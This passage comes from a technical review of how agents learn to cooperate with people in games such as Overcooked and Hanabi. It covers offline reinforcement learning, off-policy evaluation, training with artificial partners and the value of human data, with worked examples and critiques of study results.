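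Swamy and colleagues later decided that this kind of task was a poor test, because most wrong predictions still had the other car moving aside and so led to the right plan. In the merging task, the black-box model usually caught up with the goal-based model but did not outperform it. Some of the goal-based model's success was luck. It wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver, who tried to stay in front of the robot, would slow down, so the robot merged. This earned more reward in the long run than the plan its short-range planner would have chosen with accurate predictions.

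Swamy and colleagues still expect a black-box model to perform better in general if it has enough data from the right situations. When data is scarce, both versions favour a model with sensible built-in assumptions, even if some are wrong. How wrong those assumptions can safely be with real drivers is unknown.

### Learning from old recordings

An agent can also apply model-free learning to recorded games that other people played. *Offline reinforcement learning* splits each recording into single steps (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state, a the action of the player whose role the agent will take, r the reward and s′ the next state. It then applies the Q-learning update to each step, moving Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest estimated value among the actions available in s′. Since s′ already reflects the partner's response, the agent doesn't need a model to predict it.

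*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used this in the kitchen game to combine pieces of behaviour from different recordings. In one game, a player drops a plate on a counter because they have changed their mind. In another, a player notices a plate beside them, picks it up and serves the soup. The agent learns from the second recording that the state "plate beside the partner" has a high value. The update then passes this value back to the action in the first recording that led to a similar state. The agent can therefore learn to put a plate down for its partner even though nobody in the data did so on purpose.

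#### Actions nobody took

Using the highest estimate tends to overstate a state's value when the recordings lack some of the actions. Suppose all six actions in s′ are truly worth 10, but people only ever took two of them there. The network's estimates for those two are accurate, while its estimate for each of the other four is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 15/16, so the maximum is usually 15. The update then passes the inflated value back to earlier states. An agent learning live would try the overrated action and find that it is worth less than estimated, but an offline agent never gets to try it.

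This is the optimiser's curse again, with errors in Q taking the place of errors in Ĥ. Hong and colleagues handled it with *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty to the training loss for each recorded step:

log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_rec)

where a_rec is the action the person took. If all six actions have a value of 10, the penalty is log 6, or 1.79. If the value of one unrecorded action rises to 15, it jumps to 5.03. Training therefore pushes down high values that the recordings don't support.

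The penalty equals the cross-entropy loss of a clone that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). So the method still favours imitation, but of the person in the agent's own role, and it doesn't predict what the partner will do. A good action missing from the data will probably stay unused, so if nobody had ever put a plate on a counter, the agent probably wouldn't have learned to do it.

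#### The test with ten people

Hong and colleagues collected 20 ordinary games between people and 5 in which one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to counters. Each game lasted 1,200 steps. They then changed the rewards so that a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it (in Asymmetric Advantages) or if it contained only tomatoes (in Forced Coordination). They recalculated the rewards in the recordings to match and trained the agent on those recordings without a simulator.

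Ten people played with the finished agents, for a total of 30 games per method in each kitchen. The offline agent scored higher than a clone of the players, a clone trained on only the ten best games, and an agent trained in a simulator with a population of self-play partners. In one game, it set a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found that this sequence never appeared in the recordings.

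They also report that the team scored much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, and take this as a sign that coordination improved. But a game begins with empty pots, so even a pair whose behaviour never changed would probably score less at the start.

In a second experiment, the agent needed to change its partner's habits, for instance by standing in front of the onions until the partner switched to tomatoes. Plain offline learning did poorly because the agent used only the current state. Adding a network that summarised the partner's recent behaviour helped a lot, more than giving the agent a memory did. With a programmed partner who always chose onions, all the methods scored about the same, so the gain with people came from influencing them.

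Hong and colleagues trained that summary by using it to predict the next state, which depends on what the partner does, so the best agent did learn a predictive model of people, although it never practised against one. Neither experiment included an agent trained as a best response to a clone, so they don't show whether 20 or 25 games are better used for offline learning or for a human model.

### Estimating a new policy's score from old recordings

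A designer with several candidate policies may only want to know which would do best. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under a different policy to estimate how well each candidate would perform. Its basic method, *importance sampling*, needs no model of the person.

Let μ be the policy that chose the system's actions in the recordings and π the new policy. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the system's action probabilities, the person's response probabilities and any other chance events. Switching from μ to π changes only the system's part, so the rest cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

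w = [π(a₁ | h₁)/μ(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T)/μ(a_T | h_T)]

Here h_t is everything that has happened before step t, and w is the *importance weight*, which states how many times more likely the episode would be under the new policy. With m recorded episodes and returns Gᵢ, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (w₁G₁ + … + w_m G_m)/m

For example, suppose a tutoring program has given each student two exercises and tossed a coin each time to choose an easy or a hard one. The new policy always gives a hard exercise and then an easy one. A student who got that sequence has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and everybody else has a weight of 0. If two of eight students got the sequence, and one solved both exercises while the other solved one, the estimate is (4 × 2 + 4 × 1)/8 = 1.5, the average number those two solved.

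With different coin flips, three of the eight might have received the sequence. If they solved 2, 1 and 1, the estimate would be 16/8 = 2, although their average is 1.33. Such errors cancel over many datasets, so the estimate is unbiased. Dividing 16 by the sum of the weights (12) instead gives 1.33. Estimates made this way vary less between datasets but are biased when data are few.

#### Why long episodes defeat it

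The weights become more extreme with every decision. Suppose the recorded policy always chose between two options with equal probability and every episode had a return of 1, so all the variation comes from the weights. If ρ is the ratio π/μ at one step, the variance of w after T independent steps is (E[ρ²])ᵀ − 1.

| Decisions | Variance of w if the new policy always takes one option | Variance of w if it takes the options 60% and 40% of the time |
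|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 63 | 0.27 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.19 |
| 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | about 6.5 million |

Suppose a policy always takes the same option and its true value is 1. With 11,300 recorded episodes, the estimate of that value has a standard error of 0.07 after six decisions and 9.6 after 20. In a 400-step kitchen game, even a slight change of policy makes the estimate useless. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise reports success in short settings, such as educational games, and high variance in long ones.

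Importance sampling also can't evaluate actions that the recorded policy never took. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) states the usual condition that the recorded policy must have some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

Recordings of two people add another difficulty. The agent will replace one of them, and nobody knows μ, the probabilities with which that person chose their actions. The designer has to estimate μ, typically with a clone, so errors in a human model still affect the weights.

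### Choosing lessons in a fractions game

The data in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) suited the method unusually well. They came from Refraction, a game in which children split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. Many children gave up early, so the researchers wanted to order the game's seven concepts in a way that would keep them playing. A policy made only six decisions, and the rules allowed 560 fixed orders.

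For about six weeks, the game chose each concept at random from those allowed, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. Because the choices were random, the researchers knew μ exactly and every allowed action appeared in the data. The reward was the number of concepts a player completed after the first one. To reduce variance, Mandel and colleagues weighted each reward only by the choices made before it, since later choices can't affect it. They also trained and tested policies on data from different weeks, because the mix of players changed with school holidays.

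They then compared many ways of learning a policy. Several modelled the player as having hidden states, which might correspond to moods or skill levels. Models with 15 or 20 states predicted new players' behaviour better than a model with 10, but the 10-state model led to the policy with the highest estimated reward.

A live test with 2,000 new players, 500 for each of four policies, supported this choice. The adaptive policy from the 10-state model earned 32% more reward than random order (p = 0.002) and also beat the order the game's designers had chosen. The designers' order did no better than random, and the best fixed order was not significantly better than random (p = 0.11). All four results fell within the ranges predicted by importance sampling, though the ranges were wide.

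The winning policy came from a human model, although the evaluation did not need one. Mandel and colleagues also tried to find policies without a human model, by searching directly for the policy with the highest importance-sampling estimate. The policies they found this way did poorly on data from other weeks, probably in part because of the optimiser's curse.

#### How an unbiased estimate can favour the worse policy

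Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill prove in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (2017) that even when importance sampling is used to compare only two policies, it can pick the worse one more often than not.

Suppose a program recorded 500 episodes, each with ten random choices between two options. Policy A always makes the same ten choices and earns 1. Policy B chooses at random, as the program did, and earns 0.5 on average. An episode matches A with probability 1/1,024, so there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 does. A's estimate is then 0, B's is about 0.5, and the designer picks B. In the other 39% of datasets, A's estimate is at least 2.05. A's estimate is right on average because these overestimates balance the zeros, but it leads to the wrong choice in most datasets.

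Doroudi and colleagues also show that the method unreasonably favours policies with shorter episodes. A tutor whose students quit early could benefit from this.

One way to keep the weights under control is to treat each teaching decision as a separate problem with no later steps. Schmucker (2025) describes *bandit* algorithms of this kind, which use data from a running tutoring system to find the decision that works best for students overall, or for students with a particular level of prior knowledge. These algorithms can miss pairs of decisions that work well only together, which full reinforcement learning can find.

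#### Several student models instead of one

When episodes are too long for importance sampling, a designer may have to use human models but can avoid relying on a single one. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), also by Doroudi and colleagues, warns that simulated students can make a new teaching method look better than it is. It proposes testing each policy on several student models, including some that were not used to create it.

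Suppose a designer fits three student models and derives a policy from the first. If the policy beats the current lessons by 10 points with that model but loses by 2 and 5 points with the others, its apparent advantage probably depends on the first model's assumptions. If it beats the current lessons with all three, a classroom trial is more promising. The paper applies the method to a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, and finds that it can help identify policies that may fail with real students and policies that may help them.

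The three models can still share a mistake, for example if none allows for students who get bored. An average over students can also hide differences between them. *Get a Head Start*, by Gao, Yang and Chi, points out that different groups of students can benefit from different teaching policies, so the policy with the best average may be wrong for many of them.

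## Can an agent learn to work with people without any human data?

In the kitchen game, it can. Several agents that trained only with artificial partners have worked with people as well as agents trained against a clone, or better. Instead of fitting one human model Ĥ, the designer builds a collection of artificial partners π₁, …, π_K and trains the agent to do well with them on average:

π̂ = the π that maximises [J(π, π₁) + … + J(π, π_K)]/K

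Training on this average can teach an agent to adapt to its partner. Suppose half the partners in the ring-shaped kitchen circle clockwise and half anticlockwise, and a game is worth 100 points if both cooks go the same way and 20 if they don't. An agent that always goes clockwise averages 60 points. An agent that waits to see which way its partner sets off, then goes the same way, loses 1 point by waiting and averages 99. If every partner went clockwise, waiting would only lose a point, so training would discourage it.

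The designer no longer needs recordings for training, but has to decide which partners to include.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues' method, *fictitious co-play*, begins by training 32 agents through self-play, each with different random starting weights. The agents train separately, so they can settle on different conventions.

The designer saves copies of each agent during training and keeps three: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the copy whose reward came closest to half the finished agent's. This gives 96 partners of very different skill, and the weaker ones require no extra training. Finally, a new agent trains with a partner drawn at random from the 96 for each game. The partners' weights are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

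The weaker copies mattered most. The table shows average deliveries in 540-step games. The test partners are a model trained to imitate people in one column and untrained networks in the other.

| Copies used as training partners | Tested with the clone | Tested with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, half-trained and finished | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Finished only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Finished only, with four network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

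The method still averaged 8.4 deliveries with the clone when it used all three copies of only four agents, far more than with 32 finished agents. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 added almost nothing.

In the trial with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with the clone-trained agent, the self-play agent, the population of 32 agents trained together, or a version of the fictitious co-play agent trained only with fully trained partners (p < .001 for each). Participants narrowly preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the clone-trained one (p = .047). The fictitious co-play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

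### Reading actions literally

Fictitious co-play exposes an agent to many conventions, whereas off-belief learning, in its basic form, prevents arbitrary conventions from arising. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed off-belief learning for games with hidden information, such as Hanabi.

The agent evaluates its choices as if a fixed policy π₀ had taken every action so far and everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If h is what a player has seen and s is a full state of the game, including the hidden cards, the value of the player's position is

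V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h, π₀) · V₁(s)

P(s | h, π₀) is the probability of s if π₀ produced the history h, and V₁(s) is the expected score from s when everybody follows π₁.

At the first level, π₀ picks actions at random. Suppose the literal content of a hint leaves a 40% chance that a card is playable. If the partner gives such hints whenever the card is playable and one time in ten when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

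0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 87%

A random player would give the hint equally often in both cases, so the probability stays at 40%. A level-1 agent always reasons this way, so a hint can't acquire an agreed meaning. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of their literal content.

A small game shows why the method treats past and future differently. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet too, or end the game and gain 1 point. Unless she ends the game, Bob either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops and gains half a point.

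Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 when paired with their own copies. Separate training runs choose opposite codes about half the time, so agents from different runs average roughly zero when paired. In off-belief learning, Bob treats Alice's use of the light as a random action. Guessing would then earn nothing on average, so he would stop, which earns 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from stopping, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so agents from every run remove it.

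An ordinary best response to a random partner would miss this solution, because it is computed on the assumption that Bob will still act at random after seeing the pet. Under that assumption, giving up reward to show him the pet gains nothing.

Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents. The proof requires players to take turns. In a game with simultaneous moves, such as the kitchen or the ten levers, the designer has to impose an artificial order, which can affect the result.

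Repeating the procedure gradually brings conventions back. Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, so it assumes the partner tends to give helpful hints, which raises the 40% in the example. At level 4, Hanabi agents from separate runs averaged 23.8 points with one another and 24.1 with copies of themselves. The average with a clone of human players rose from 13.6 at level 1 to 16.8 at level 4. Hu and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

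### Partners with hidden preferences

Self-play partners all pursue the official score, which people may not do. Yu, Gao and colleagues, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, train some partners on a hidden reward instead:

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures a feature of play, such as putting a tomato in a pot, and each weight w sets how much the partner likes or dislikes it. Different weights produce partners with different preferences. The method, *hidden-utility self-play*, trains an agent with a mixture of these partners and ordinary ones. It discards near-duplicate partners, because keeping them made the agent worse in two of the three kitchens where Yu and colleagues tested this.

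One kitchen, Distant Tomato, has onions close by and tomatoes further away. Onion soup is the better choice, and a mixed soup earns nothing. In an example game with a programmed partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the fictitious co-play agent scored 0 and the hidden-utility agent scored 300.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. Some people did favour tomatoes. Agents trained with ordinary partners often dropped onions into pots that already held tomatoes. The hidden-utility agent made this mistake least and was the only one to add tomatoes to a pot that somebody had started filling with them. When people made onion soup, the hidden-utility agent did about as well as the others.

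### Partners from a generative model

A designer can also train a network to generate new partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, do this with a *variational autoencoder*, in a method they call GAMMA. One part of the network, the encoder, summarises a recorded game τ as a probability distribution q over a list of 16 numbers, z. The other part, the decoder, predicts each of the player's actions from z and the player's history so far, hₜ. Training maximises the average of

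Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, hₜ) − β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The sum is the behaviour cloning objective with z as an extra input. Clockwise and anticlockwise cooks can have different values of z, so the network doesn't have to average them into one inconsistent cook. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight β, keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution. The designer can then draw a random z from that distribution at the start of each training game, and the decoder will usually act as a plausible partner with a consistent style.

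The recorded games can come from artificial agents. Liang and colleagues used 100,000 games between agents in a population. To steer the model with a little human data, they encoded 20 to 50 human games, averaged the resulting z values, and drew new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. They also trained the network further on the human games.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen where players choose between onion and tomato soup. The table shows average scores for seven of the agents. Agents in the maximum-entropy population received a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

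| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Onion-or-tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of that population | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of people | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of people | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the maximum-entropy population, steered with human games | 91 | 93 |

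The generative model helped with both artificial populations, although the gain from 76 to 81 was not significant (p = 0.64). The steered agent scored highest in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in the onion-or-tomato kitchen could be due to chance (p = 0.43).

The clone-trained agent easily beat the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. The population here had eight agents instead of 32, but that probably explains only part of the difference. When Strouse and colleagues reduced their population from 32 to eight, their agent's deliveries with their clone fell by only 1.5, from 10.6.

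The trial's uncertainty is probably larger than Liang and colleagues report. Their standard errors are between 1 and 3 points, and one p-value is 10⁻¹¹³, which is implausibly small if 80 people each played one game with each agent.

### Identifying the partner during the game

An agent trained with many kinds of partner still has to identify which kind it is playing with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that does this explicitly. The method also starts with a variational autoencoder fitted to games between artificial agents, but then groups the z values into clusters and treats each cluster as a type of partner. The agent trains with partners generated from every cluster and is given each partner's cluster.

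With a new partner, the agent has to infer the cluster. It gives each of the K clusters a weight w and updates the weights after every action the partner takes. If p is the probability that a cluster gave to that action, the update is

w ← w · pᵑ, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

The agent responds to the cluster with the largest weight. The second line, called *fixed share*, keeps any cluster's weight from falling too far below the others, so the agent can react if its partner changes strategy.

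For example, take two clusters and the settings used for TALENTS, η = 0.2 and α = 0.4. If the first cluster consistently assigns the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 and the second assigns them 0.4, the first cluster's weight settles at about 0.55. If the partner then changes strategy and the probabilities reverse, the second cluster has the larger weight after two actions. Without fixed share, the first cluster's weight would be about a million times the second's after 100 actions, and it would take another 100 actions with the probabilities reversed to make the weights equal.

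In the human trial, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA agent and one with an ordinary best response to the same artificial population. The game had two recipes and time limits on orders, and each person played in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored higher than both other agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 overall, p < .05 for each comparison). Participants also rated it above the ordinary best response for fluency and trust. The researchers excluded inactive players, which probably left about 86 people in the analysis of scores, judging by the degrees of freedom.

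TALENTS is weaker when the agent depends heavily on its partner. In tests with unfamiliar artificial partners, the version trained on the same type of population as in the human trial averaged 842 points in an open kitchen, compared with 470 for the ordinary best response. In a kitchen modelled on Forced Coordination, it averaged 57, compared with 79 for the ordinary best response. The researchers suspect that TALENTS trained with too many unhelpful partners there, so it rarely received a reward to learn from.

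### New partners in new kitchens

Most of these agents practised in the same kitchens where people later tested them. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a method that varies the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained eight agents by self-play across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late copies of each, and held two agents back for testing. A new agent then trained with the other six and their earlier copies, also across many kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating to some extent what the partner will do.

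Varying only the partners or only the environment during training may not be enough, as a simpler task shows. Two agents earn a reward when both stand on the same goal, and there are two goals to choose from. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents failed when the goals moved to new places. An agent trained by self-play with many goal positions, the approach Jha and colleagues had used in the kitchen, coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, it earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners and positions.

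In the human trial, each of the 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five agents, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

The agent's internal state contained information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use it to tell early, middle and late artificial partners apart, and its accuracy improved during a game. In games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. The agent also acted on these differences. In one situation with two partly filled pots, it used the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, but with a weak partner it went to the pot that needed only one more onion, to make sure at least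 one soup got started.

### Do artificial partners need to resemble people?

Artificial partners may never do some of the things people do, so the agent cannot practise responding to those things. In one population that Liang and colleagues tested, whose members learn deliberately incompatible conventions, none learned to cook with tomatoes. The agent trained with them scored 57 with people in Counter Circuit but only 27 in the onion-or-tomato kitchen. The generative model raised the second score only to 35, since it had no examples of tomato cooking to learn from.

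In Hanabi, Fukushima and Puphal found that no level of off-belief learning comes close to people in using indirect reference, where a hint about one card prompts the partner to play another. In their sample of games not selected by score, 2.64% of people's plays came straight after a colour hint about a different card, compared with 0.28% for level 5. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because level 5 averages 24.2 points when playing with copies of itself, while the human games averaged 18.5.

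Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method itself may rule out the convention. Each level interprets a hint as if the previous level had given it. If no earlier level hints at one card to get another played, the next level has no reason to read a hint that way.

Training with a wide range of partners can matter more than training with realistic ones, because the agent only needs to have trained with a partner who called for the same response as the person it now plays with. An untrained network moves aimlessly for different reasons than a confused beginner does, but in both cases the agent should get on with the cooking and stay out of the way. This would explain why unskilled copies helped Strouse and colleagues' agent so much when it played with people.

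The breadth of an agent's training depends on more than how much its partners differ, though. Zhang and colleagues measured how far partners' action probabilities diverged in the same situations. Averaged across the five original kitchens, their own partners scored 0.30, slightly below the fictitious co-play population at 0.31 and well below the deliberately incompatible population at 0.43. Yet their agent did best with people. The variety of kitchens and the prediction task may have mattered more than the differences between partners.

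The trial by Liang and colleagues comes closest to showing how much it helps to make varied artificial partners more human-like. Steering the generative model towards human play raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the other kitchen. Based on the trial's standard errors, the first gain is nearly three times its own standard error, and the second is only slightly larger than its own. So a few dozen human games probably helped, but much less than the choice of artificial population did.

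These results may not carry over to games that rely more on agreed meanings. Gessler and colleagues traced most failures between artificial agents in the original kitchen game to a narrow range of training states. They also built a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which even exhaustive coverage of states was not enough for good coordination. An agent can see which way a cook is walking and follow, but it can't work out an unfamiliar hint convention from a single hint.

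### Scarce data at the testing stage

Designers who train agents without human data still need some human data to build the proxies that help them choose between those agents. Strouse and colleagues selected agents for their human trial using artificial test partners, including a clone fitted to half of the five games they had recorded per kitchen. Zhang and colleagues fitted their test proxies to five recorded games per kitchen, except for Forced Coordination, where they used only three.

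Five games include at most ten people. If one person in ten has some habit, there is a 35% chance that none of those ten has it, and with three games the chance is 53%. Running more test games with the proxy gives a more precise estimate of the agent's return with the proxy, J(π, H′), but doesn't change the difference between the proxy and real people.

Four of these studies tested agents with both proxies and people.

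| Study | Result with proxies | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious co-play first; clone-trained agent ahead of self-play | The same |
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden-utility agent ahead in Asymmetric Advantages, level with the best rival in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit | Level in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, clearly ahead in Counter Circuit |
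| Liang and colleagues | Steered agent no better than the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit by the end of training | Steered agent ahead, 91 to 54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent trained with varied partners and kitchens first | The same |

Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their proxies, which came from Carroll and colleagues and, they say, could not reproduce the range of human behaviour. But they had only about a dozen volunteers per kitchen, so chance could explain some of it.

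In the study by Liang and colleagues, the likely cause is that the clone-trained agent's practice partner made some of the same mistakes as the proxy. Using a proxy to compare agents trained with and without human data therefore biases the comparison towards those trained with it.

Zhang and colleagues compared only agents trained without human data, so their test avoids this bias. Still, the agreement on first place is limited evidence that their proxies rank agents correctly, because a random ranking of the six agents would put people's favourite first one time in six. The proxy result is also an average over five kitchens, while people played in only two.

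## What does more or richer human data buy?

The Hanabi benchmark of Dizdarević and colleagues gives the most direct measure of the value of extra human games, because it includes the same kind of agent trained with a small set of games and with a very large one.

### A hundred times as many games

The public release has 1,858 two-player games, with 1,000 meant for training and 858 for choosing between versions of a model. Dizdarević and colleagues fitted a clone to the 1,000 training games, trained a best response to it, and ran 1,000 test games with the human proxies. They also trained a best response to a clone fitted to their full dataset, which had about 99,000 two-player games after they held some out. For three players, the smaller training set had 1,000 games and the larger had about 46,000. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy on human moves in unseen games.

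| Agent | Human games used | Score, two players | Loss, two players | Score, three players | Loss, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a small clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Self-play anchored to a small clone | 1,000 | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
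| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| Small clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
| Best response to a large clone | 99,000 or 46,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 7.53 |
| The proxies with their own copies | 99,000 or 46,000 | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 0.62 |

(Other-Play stops agents from relying on arbitrary differences between interchangeable things, such as the colours in Hanabi.)

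About 100 times as much data raised the best response's score by 3.2 points with two players, and 46 times as much raised it by 6.9 points with three. The gain could be smaller with real people, because the proxies learned from the same full dataset as the large clone and probably share many of its mistakes. With two players, the best response to that clone scored almost as well with the proxies as the proxies score with copies of themselves.

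Whether 1,000 human games are worth using depends on which method the designer would otherwise use. With two players, the best response to the small clone scored 5.4 points more than fictitious co-play but 1.6 fewer than off-belief learning. Luck in the test games is unlikely to explain the 1.6-point gap, because scores lie between 0 and 25. Their standard deviation therefore can't exceed 12.5, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 test games can't exceed 0.4. The network design may explain some of the gap, because only the off-belief agent could remember earlier turns.

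If each tenfold increase in data added the same number of points, a best response would need roughly 10,600 games to match off-belief learning. That estimate comes from a line through only two results, and the higher one probably benefits from shared mistakes, so the real number may be larger.

In Dizdarević and colleagues' three-player tests, the best response to a clone trained on 1,000 games scored lower than Other-Play, which uses no human data. The same games produced a better agent when used as a starting point and anchor for self-play. There was no trained off-belief agent to test with three players. Three-player clones lose all their lives in most games even after training on the full dataset, so a best response probably spends much of its practice in games it can't save. With two players, the best response scored 6.7 points higher than the self-play agent that used the same data.

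Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't make good use of small human datasets in this game. Their best responses were trained first by ordinary self-play and then with a clone. A designer could instead start with an off-belief agent and adjust it using the 1,000 games, but no agent in the table combines off-belief learning with human data.

### Predicting people well and playing badly with them

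In the two-player results, the small clone has both the lowest loss and the lowest score of the first seven agents. Across those seven, the rank correlation between prediction accuracy and score is −0.21, so the better predictors were, if anything, slightly worse partners.

The clone does badly because a few mistakes can ruin a game of Hanabi. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns, so each player makes about 33 moves. If each of the clone's moves had an independent 10% chance of losing a life, it would lose all three lives, and so score zero, in 65% of games even with a perfect partner. With a 5% chance, it would do so in 23% of games. The clone's median score was zero. The prediction loss is an average over all moves, most of which are routine, so it hardly reflects these mistakes.

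By contrast, the best response to the small clone plays well but predicts people's moves poorly. Its loss of 10.82 is far worse than the 3.0 from giving all 20 possible actions equal probability. Reinforcement learning concentrated nearly all its probability on its own choices, leaving almost none for many of the moves people made. It chose the same move as the recorded player only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clone. But a Hanabi position often has several reasonable moves, so an agent can choose differently from a particular person and still be a good partner.

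This makes prediction loss a poor way to choose between agents. Dizdarević and colleagues used it to pick the best of three versions of each agent trained on human data, but the versions differed so little that the choice probably didn't matter.

### How closely the test partners resemble people

Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies by first training clones on the full dataset. After each pass through the data, they ran 5,000 games between copies of the clone and kept the network weights with the highest average score. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. This almost eliminated games with a score of zero. In the three-player game, the share of such games fell from 76% to 0.3% in one case and from 66% to 0.2% in the other.

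The researchers then checked whether the proxies still played like people. Both two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they came from. They gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people, and had about as much information about the cards they played as people did. The researchers also reviewed one game move by move and judged that the proxies followed the community's conventions on 88% of moves. Three of the proxies' eight errors were failures to play a card that a hint had marked as playable.

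The strength of the penalty involves a compromise, as a separate experiment with one clone showed.

| Penalty weight | Human moves predicted | Games scoring zero (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.13 | 61% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 3 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 113 |

When trained without a penalty, the agent still played fairly well with copies of itself but no longer followed human conventions. A very strong penalty made it keep more of the clone's blunders.

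These checks can't rule out important differences between the proxies and people. Most are averages, which would barely change if a proxy lacked the rare conventions that small clones lose. Even a perfect proxy would represent only the trained club players in the recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues call games with real people the ultimate validation of the proxies, but leave those games to future work.

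### Situations that only the agent creates

More games between people would not necessarily show how people react to an agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) points out that in Hanabi games between people, all players start with some basic level of reasoning, so the recordings probably miss large parts of the game. They are also unlikely to show what happens when someone loses trust in a partner. For instance, a person might stop acting on hints after receiving three senseless ones.

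In the kitchen game, people may gradually change how much work they leave to an agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* reports that the number of dishes the person and the agent each delivered varied over repeated episodes, but their total stayed about the same. Recordings of two people playing together wouldn't show how a person divides the work with an agent that doesn't tire.

Recordings of human pairs are still informative. Carroll and colleagues tested their models on the games from their trial with 60 people. The clones predicted people's moves much better than the self-play agents did, but they were much worse at predicting people than at predicting the proxy.

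To correct the remaining errors, Carroll and colleagues proposed regularly collecting new games between people and the current agent, but they did not try this. The idea comes from DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in their work on compounding mistakes. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, a clone acts, an expert states what the clone should have done in each situation it reached, and the clone retrains on all the data so far.

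1. Fit a human model to recorded games between people.
2. Train an agent as a best response to the model.
3. Have people play with the agent, and record what they do.
4. Add the new games to the old ones and refit the model to all of them.
5. Train the agent again and return to step 3, until its score with people stops improving.

No expert has to label anything, because the person's own moves provide the correct answers.

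Suppose partners take an abandoned dish half the time, but took four of the five in the first recordings. In the resulting model, leaving a dish is worth 8 points and carrying it is worth 6, so the agent leaves dishes. If the next round includes 20 more abandoned dishes, partners will take about 10 of them. The combined estimate of the probability that a partner takes a dish then falls to 14/25, or 0.56, and the agent goes back to carrying. There is a 25% chance that the estimate stays above 0.6, but the agent then keeps leaving dishes, so the next round provides more evidence.

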